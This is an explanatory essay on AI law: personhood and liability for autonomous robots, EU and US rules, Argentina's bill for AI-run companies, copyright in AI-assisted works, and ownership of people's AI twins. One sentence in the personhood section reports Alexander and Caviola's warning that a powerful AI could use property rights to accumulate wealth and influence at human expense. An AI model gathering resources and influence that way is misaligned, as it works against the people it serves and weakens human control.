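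In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) report an argument for personhood by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who suggest that advanced AI systems might be easier to hold to account if they could own property and make contracts. An AI agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might make it obey the law. This would give personhood a purpose that insurance cannot serve. But Alexander and Caviola say researchers still need to find out whether legal incentives would influence such a system, and they warn that a powerful AI could use property rights to accumulate wealth and influence at human expense.

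Fenwick and Wrbka conclude only that there may be "some value in revisiting personhood", at least for harm that AI causes in certain situations. The robot example supports them only if no company is both easy to identify and able to pay, and somebody has set aside enough money beforehand.

### Avatars and access to justice

In a January 2024 chapter, Fenwick and Wrbka proposed treating avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds, as agents of real persons, and rejected personhood for them outright. They expected many separate virtual worlds, in which one person might have many avatars. According to the abstract in Kyushu University's record, they argued that when an avatar does wrong, finding the human or company behind it matters more than the avatar's own liability.

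In *The avatar law and (cyber) transnational contracts*, Kozuka sets out three ways to treat an avatar: as a device, an agent, or a separate legal person. Fenwick and Wrbka's choice of "agent" is slightly awkward, because the law normally expects an agent to be a person. "Device" would be simpler for an avatar that only does what its user tells it to, though "agent" suits one that negotiates or trades while its user is away.

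The pair's positions on AI systems and avatars are consistent if the test is whether a person controlled the act. With an ordinary avatar, the difficulty is finding out who was using the account, and a platform's records may show that. With an autonomous robot, the victim may know every company involved and still be unable to show which of them caused the harm. Legal personhood for the robot might therefore give the victim a party to sue, while for an avatar it would help the user avoid responsibility.

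That distinction weakens as avatars become autonomous. An AI twin that makes deals overnight clearly acts for a particular person, but that person may not have foreseen or wanted the deals. Fenwick's later work with Jurcys treats the twin as the property of the person it copies. If unpredictability is a reason to reconsider personhood for robots, it should be a reason to reconsider it for avatars too. Most delivery robots also have a known owner, so if that is enough to rule out personhood for avatars, it rules it out for those robots as well.

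In a later chapter, *Liability for Autonomous Systems* (2024), Wrbka and Fenwick put access to justice, meaning victims' ability to obtain remedies and relief, ahead of conceptual debates about which regulatory solution is appropriate. By that standard, lawmakers should use personhood only if it gets victims paid when other rules do not. Compulsory insurance with a direct claim against the insurer serves the pedestrian better than personhood does.

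The test helps correct a debate that often turns into an argument about what machines are. But it is incomplete, because a tax-funded scheme that paid every victim within a week would pass it and cost careless manufacturers nothing.

The 2025 multi-expert paper on AI agents adds little on this question. Its abstract lists "attribution and shared accountability in decision-making" among the challenges and calls for transparent accountability mechanisms, but it does not identify Fenwick's contribution.

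### The law in December 2026

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume that a breach of duty caused the damage if the victim showed that the breach had occurred and was reasonably likely to have affected the AI system's performance. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

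The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still governs a robot sold before then. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, courts can presume it if the victim shows that it is likely.

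These rules address much of Fenwick and Wrbka's concern about tracing harm. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to split the cost. This helps the victim more than suing a robot with a small fund would.

Some gaps remain. The product must still be defective, and a robot can injure someone without being defective. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The 2019 expert group wanted to abolish this defence, and member states may exclude it. It could matter most for unforeseeable behaviour, which is what makes personhood attractive to its supporters. Claims against a careless operator still depend on national law.

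Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to Alexander and Caviola, and legislators in twelve US states have introduced such bills since 2022. The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no legal rights or duties anyway. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, and they appear broad enough to block even a narrow form whose only purpose is to compensate victims.

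Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "non-human corporations", companies that AI agents or robots would run and that could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei argues that personhood gives victims assets to claim against, and that greater risks strengthen the case for it. His reasoning resembles Fenwick and Wrbka's, but he compares personhood with having no protection at all, when victims can already sue the company that deployed the AI.

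The draft does keep some humans responsible. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous type of company needs a human representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the bill returned to debate in a Senate committee in August. It had not passed by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Fenwick and Wrbka's version of personhood depends on money that others have set aside for victims, so for anyone such a company injures after its formation, the bill's rules on capital and insurance would matter more than the promoter's liability.

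## Who owns AI-assisted works and digital copies of people

An AI system without legal personhood cannot own what it writes or draws, so the rights in its output must go to a human, a company or nobody. Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI*, argue that these rights should usually go to the person using the tool, and that US copyright law can reach this result without new rules. They later addressed the harder problem of who owns an AI system that imitates a real person.

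### David Guetta's Eminem verse

Their main example is a track that the French DJ David Guetta played at a concert in early 2023. Guetta asked one AI tool to "Write a verse in the style of Eminem about the Future Rave", a kind of dance music associated with Guetta, and used another to perform the words in the rapper's voice. He then added music and played the track. He said people "went nuts", but that he would not release it, out of respect for Eminem and because the law was unclear.

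Fenwick and Jurcys divide this work into five stages. Guetta first had the idea of an Eminem-style verse over future rave, before he knew what the words would be (conception). He then typed an instruction (prompting), and the software produced the lyrics and voice (generation). Next, he edited the results and combined them with music, and he could have gone back and prompted again (refining). Finally, he decided to play the track in his set (deployment).

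A painter also starts with a rough vision, uses tools that other people made and decides whether to exhibit the result. Fenwick and Jurcys accept that prompting is new and that Guetta left generation almost entirely to AI. But they think his process differs from painting only in degree, because artists have always depended on technology and on earlier artists.

To be original under US law, a work must come from its author and show a modest degree of creativity. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory was not creative enough, and Fenwick and Jurcys infer that almost anything more expressive will pass. The author's intentions don't matter. They give the example of a botched Easter Bunny cake from a supermarket, which is original even though it presumably didn't turn out as the baker intended. In a 1951 case, an appeals judge wrote that an artist could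 adopt even a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder as her own. On this view, Guetta's work can be original even though he could not predict what the software would produce.

The comparison is flawed because the baker made the ugly cake herself, whereas software chose the words in Guetta's track. His prompt specified a style, a form and a subject. These are ideas, and Fenwick and Jurcys explain that copyright protects only the way someone expresses an idea. Guetta's best claim is to the music and to his selection and arrangement of the pieces, but Fenwick and Jurcys admit that they don't know how much refining he did. They judge the finished track as a whole, find it creative, and credit him with all of it.

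### What US authorities have protected since

The US Copyright Office had already adopted a stricter approach in March 2023, when it told applicants to disclose AI-generated material and said it would look for the human contribution. Fenwick and Jurcys object that artists never had to disclose their use of Photoshop, that the requirement may breach an international ban on formalities in copyright, and that it misunderstands how people create with AI. The Photoshop comparison is weaker than it seems, because the Office is asking who made the expression, and applicants already had to exclude material created by someone else. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to be its authors.

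In the best-known court case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. A federal appeals court ruled that a human must be the author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices can still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The ruling fits Fenwick and Jurcys's view, since they also look for a human author. But Thaler named the machine as the author, so his case does little to settle whether someone who steers a tool can claim the result.

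Jason Allen's case is much closer to Guetta's. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won first prize in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney generated and rejected his application when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he refined the picture through more than 600 prompts and compares his use of AI to photography, which the Supreme Court accepted as authorship in the nineteenth century. The Office replies that copyright protects only the expressive elements a human created. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

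The number of prompts Allen wrote matters less than how far they controlled the image. A photographer cannot predict every detail, but her choices of angle, light and moment largely determine the picture. If Allen's prompts gave him similar control, he has a good argument. If he mostly rejected pictures until he liked one, he was acting more like a client who commissions an illustrator. Fenwick and Jurcys's argument about adopting accidents would help him even then, so a win for Allen would support their reading of the law far better than the Guetta example does. If he loses, US originality law will still have been able to handle AI, but by leaving much of what people make with it unprotected.

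Fenwick and Jurcys also claimed that AI could not yet make a work entirely by itself, but that claim is now dated. An AI agent can now plan, draft and revise a long piece of work after a single instruction, which may leave the human with only conception and deployment. They do allow for a more restrictive approach where human creativity is slight, but in 2023 they treated such cases as unusual, and gave compilations of doorbell and pet-camera footage as examples.

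### Training data is a separate dispute

Fenwick and Jurcys want to treat authorship separately from whether AI companies may train models on other people's work. They argue that if a company used songs unlawfully, it should be held responsible, and a musician who used its model should not lose her copyright.

Courts have largely treated copyright infringement separately from the question of who authored an AI output. In December 2025, a New York judge allowed claims that AI-generated outputs infringe copyright to proceed in the litigation against OpenAI, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. In April 2026, a California judge allowed most of Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, to proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). Both disputes are with the companies that built the models and concern infringement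 rather than authorship.

The separation fails when an output repeats something from the training data. Under US law, copyright does not cover any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's protected material. If a musician's AI-generated chorus turned out to be from an existing song, she could not own that chorus, even if she had copied it unknowingly.

This leaves open what Eminem could object to. The 2023 article is mostly about Guetta's rights, and copyright covers Eminem's lyrics and recordings but not the sound of his voice. The work on AI twins starts instead with the person the system copies.

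### From user-held data to AI twins

It grew out of earlier papers on personal data. In 2021, Jurcys, Fenwick and four co-authors argued that property law was the right way to protect user-held data, meaning personal data that an individual keeps in a store she controls and that companies may use only with her permission. Two articles from 2022 applied this model to privacy and to international data transfers. A person would get copies of her data from Google, her fitness tracker and her doctor, put them in a store that only she can open, and run apps there instead of sending the data out.

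Most American and European scholars reject ownership of data, partly because "data" is too vague to own. Fenwick and his five co-authors respond in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) that the property would be only what is in the data store at a given time. This addresses the vagueness but severely limits the owner's right, which would not cover the copy Google still has.

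The six define an AI twin as a digital entity, built with machine learning and generative AI, that replicates key aspects of a specific person, such as knowledge, personality, values, appearance or voice. One example is DigiDan, a language model that researchers trained on the writings of the late philosopher Daniel Dennett so that it would answer as he might. An AI assistant or agent that books a concert ticket is not a twin, because it represents nobody in particular.

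Such copies can be fairly accurate. The paper cites research by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did when asked again. That is impressive for a questionnaire, but the shortfall would matter more if a digital twin were signing contracts on someone's behalf.

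Fenwick, Jurcys and Timo Minssen call the process "twinning" in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning* (2026), and *Who Owns My AI Twin?* adopts their four-part spectrum. Imitation copies the surface, as Guetta's Eminem voice did. Simulation models a person's reasoning or preferences. Emulation acts for her, such as by managing tasks or writing to people. Replication aims to continue her identity faithfully, possibly after death, and remains an aspiration.

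A system can move along this spectrum as it gains data and autonomy, so a chatbot that only imitates someone's tone today may later negotiate agreements for her. Jurcys and colleagues conclude that its legal treatment has to change as it does. That conclusion is sensible, but it weakens their distinction between twins and agents, because a twin that emulates a person is an agent acting in her name.

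### The ghost and the shell

The authors borrow terms from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*, calling the platform's technology the shell and the personal data the ghost. They complain that the law now favours the shell. For example, someone who designs a character in an online game usually gets only a licence to use it on the company's platform. They roughly estimate that such a character is 90 per cent shell, whereas most of a twin's value comes from the ghost. An empty data store is worthless, and a twin can move to new software and remain the same twin. They therefore base ownership of the twin on ownership of the data.

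A folder of someone's lectures cannot answer questions without a language model, which cost a great deal to build and which its developers trained on the writing of millions of other people. The authors concede that neither the "ghost" (the person's material) nor the "shell" (the model) works alone. Their better argument is that the model, unlike the person, is replaceable. But this shows only whom the digital twin represents, not who owns it, just as the subject of a biography does not own the book.

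### A professor's teaching twin

Jurcys and colleagues use property law to get from identity to ownership. They say western legal traditions recognise ownership when an asset is clearly defined, a person has exclusive control of it, and it has value to that person. Suppose a law professor gives a company 200 recorded lectures, 30 articles and ten years of emails with students, and the company hosts a twin that answers students' questions at night.

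The authors would define the asset as the data that make up the twin's knowledge, plus any settings the professor chose. They say the technical method used to build a twin is irrelevant, but it matters a great deal for defining the asset clearly. If the software looks up her documents whenever a student asks something, her data stay in a folder whose contents anyone can list. If the company instead trained the model further on her lectures, their influence is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and nobody can say where her property ends and the company's begins.

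The folder also contains other people's information. Students wrote half of the emails, colleagues co-wrote some of the articles, and the university may own the recordings. The paper draws on an economic argument for having a single owner, who bears all the costs of a decision as well as enjoying the benefits. But if the twin repeated what a student had once told the professor about an illness, the harm would fall on the student. The professor could leave the emails out, but a twin of someone's private life, built from messages and family photographs, would have little left if its owner removed everything about other people.

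**Exclusive control.** Jurcys and colleagues contrast a twin with a mechanical watch, whose maker has no further role after the sale, and with a fitness tracker, whose maker still processes the data. A twin's host is more involved than either maker. The professor has a password, but the host could change the model or close her account. Jurcys and colleagues accept that this would make her ownership an illusion, and say that the host must not be able to block her access. This makes the argument circular, because exclusive control was supposed to be a fact that justified ownership and is now a right that ownership would have to create.

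The professor could get much of this protection from a contract that guaranteed notice and stopped the company from using her data for anything else. But a contract binds only the company that signed it, while a property right could also bind whoever bought the company's assets in a bankruptcy.

**Value to the individual.** The twin easily meets this condition because it saves the professor work in the evenings and might earn her fees, but so would almost anything a person chooses to build. The university may value the twin more than she does, since the twin could keep teaching her course after she left. If the twin is property, the university can ask her to sign it over as a condition of the job.

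This is a serious objection to the whole approach. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already gives people a freely transferable property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, as the British MP Onwurah notes in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*. Jurcys and colleagues compare a digital twin to an arm or a face. People cannot sell their arms, so the comparison suggests a right that the professor could license but never give up, unlike ordinary property.

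The authors add that she must be able to move the twin to another host. If the twin works by looking up documents, she can connect the same documents to another company's model. The answers will sound somewhat different, but on the ghost theory it is the same twin. If the first company trained its own model on her lectures, she may be able to take only the files she started with. The old host would also have to delete its version so that there aren't two copies of the twin.

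### Who owns what the twin writes?

Copyright ownership is also unclear when a student asks the twin for a 1,000-word article. Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* gives three possible answers. The professor might own the article, because her years of work made the twin possible. The student might own it, because it would not exist without the prompt. Or nobody might own it, because no human wrote it. The last answer is closest to the Copyright Office's position.

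The argument for the professor owning the output is too broad, because her teaching also made her students' exam answers possible, and she doesn't own those. If the twin's output copies her articles, she can already object under whatever copyright she holds in them. The student's claim has the same problem as Guetta's, since a request for an article on a topic supplies little more than an idea.

The post proposes to "disaggregate" authorship by asking separately who supplied the knowledge, who controlled the process, who is responsible for the final version and who should be paid. It compares this to medicine's use of several definitions of death. The questions are good, particularly the one about responsibility, but a publisher who wants to buy the article still needs to know who can sign the contract.

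### The 2025 proposal for a new social contract

Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, begin with ethics. They take five minimum conditions for copying a person from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm:

- the person consents;
- the copy has at least some positive value;
- people know that they are dealing with a copy;
- its creators try to prevent foreseeable harm, such as deception or damage to reputation;
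- the copy appears only in suitable settings and doesn't replace a human whose presence matters.

A copy that meets all five conditions is permissible, though not necessarily wise. Fenwick and Jurcys think the conditions need legal force, and they add three principles. The first is a human-centric approach, in which individuals rather than companies would be the main stewards of personal data. The second is that systems would be private by default, so nobody could use the data unless the person opted in. This is firmer than Fenwick's 2017 position on privacy. It might involve encrypted storage or federated learning, in which a model learns from data that never leave the owner's device. The third is data dominion, under which people could exclude others from their data, authorise its use and share in its value.

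Data dominion is the most ambitious of these. Fenwick and Jurcys write that if a corporation makes a replica of you, you own the replica. The three property conditions cannot support this claim, because someone a company copied in secret has no control over the copy and may not know it exists. Fenwick and Jurcys also want the law to treat unauthorised copying as a form of identity theft, which is a better basis for protecting that person. Identity theft is wrong whether or not anybody owns an identity, and the usual remedy would be to delete the copy rather than give it to the person copied.

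Jurcys has a commercial interest in this debate. He co-founded Prifina, a company that develops personal data technology, and leads its AI policy. The article recommends "personal data vaults", and the 2026 paper refers readers to Prifina's site for an early experience of AI twins. His interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the prediction that most people may soon have twins and the claim that individuals would manage their own data well if they had the tools. It doesn't make the argument wrong, and the 2025 article discloses his role.

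Miyahara and Shimizu argue that copying a rare talent reduces its value. Fenwick and Jurcys mention this objection, but their three principles don't answer it. Ownership would let a star professor decide whether to copy herself, and she might accept a lower price per lecture for a far larger audience. The lecturers whose courses her digital twin replaced would have no say, because the proposal requires consent only from the person being copied.

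### The UK's digital twins bill

A bill introduced in the House of Commons on 9 September 2026 would instead ban the creation of digital twins without the explicit consent of the person concerned. Its sponsor is Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Children under 13 could not consent, and exemptions would cover cases such as educational research and people who have died. UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) lists the second reading for 13 November. Howse (2026) reports in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* that the bill is unlikely to become law without government support.

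Onwurah (2026), in *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, objects mainly to "stealth-twinning" rather than to talking replicas like that of a professor. In stealth-twinning, platforms model people from their friends, likes and purchases to predict their behaviour and target advertising. She says the definition will cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. Read literally, this covers a bookshop's recommendations as well as a deepfake. People might then face so many requests for consent that they would agree without reading them, as they do with cookies.

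The bill is broad, but it covers the case that the ownership proposal handles worst. A streaming service keeps its model of a viewer on its own servers, mixed with everyone else's data, and the viewer controls none of it. She could not meet the proposal's conditions for owning the model, but under the bill the company would need her permission to make it.

The professor is in the opposite position. The bill would make her teaching twin lawful as soon as she gave explicit consent, but nothing in Onwurah's published outline would let her move it to another host, as ownership would. Consent still has one advantage for her, because UK data protection law would let her withdraw it at any time. If she sold the twin to the university, she could not simply change her mind.
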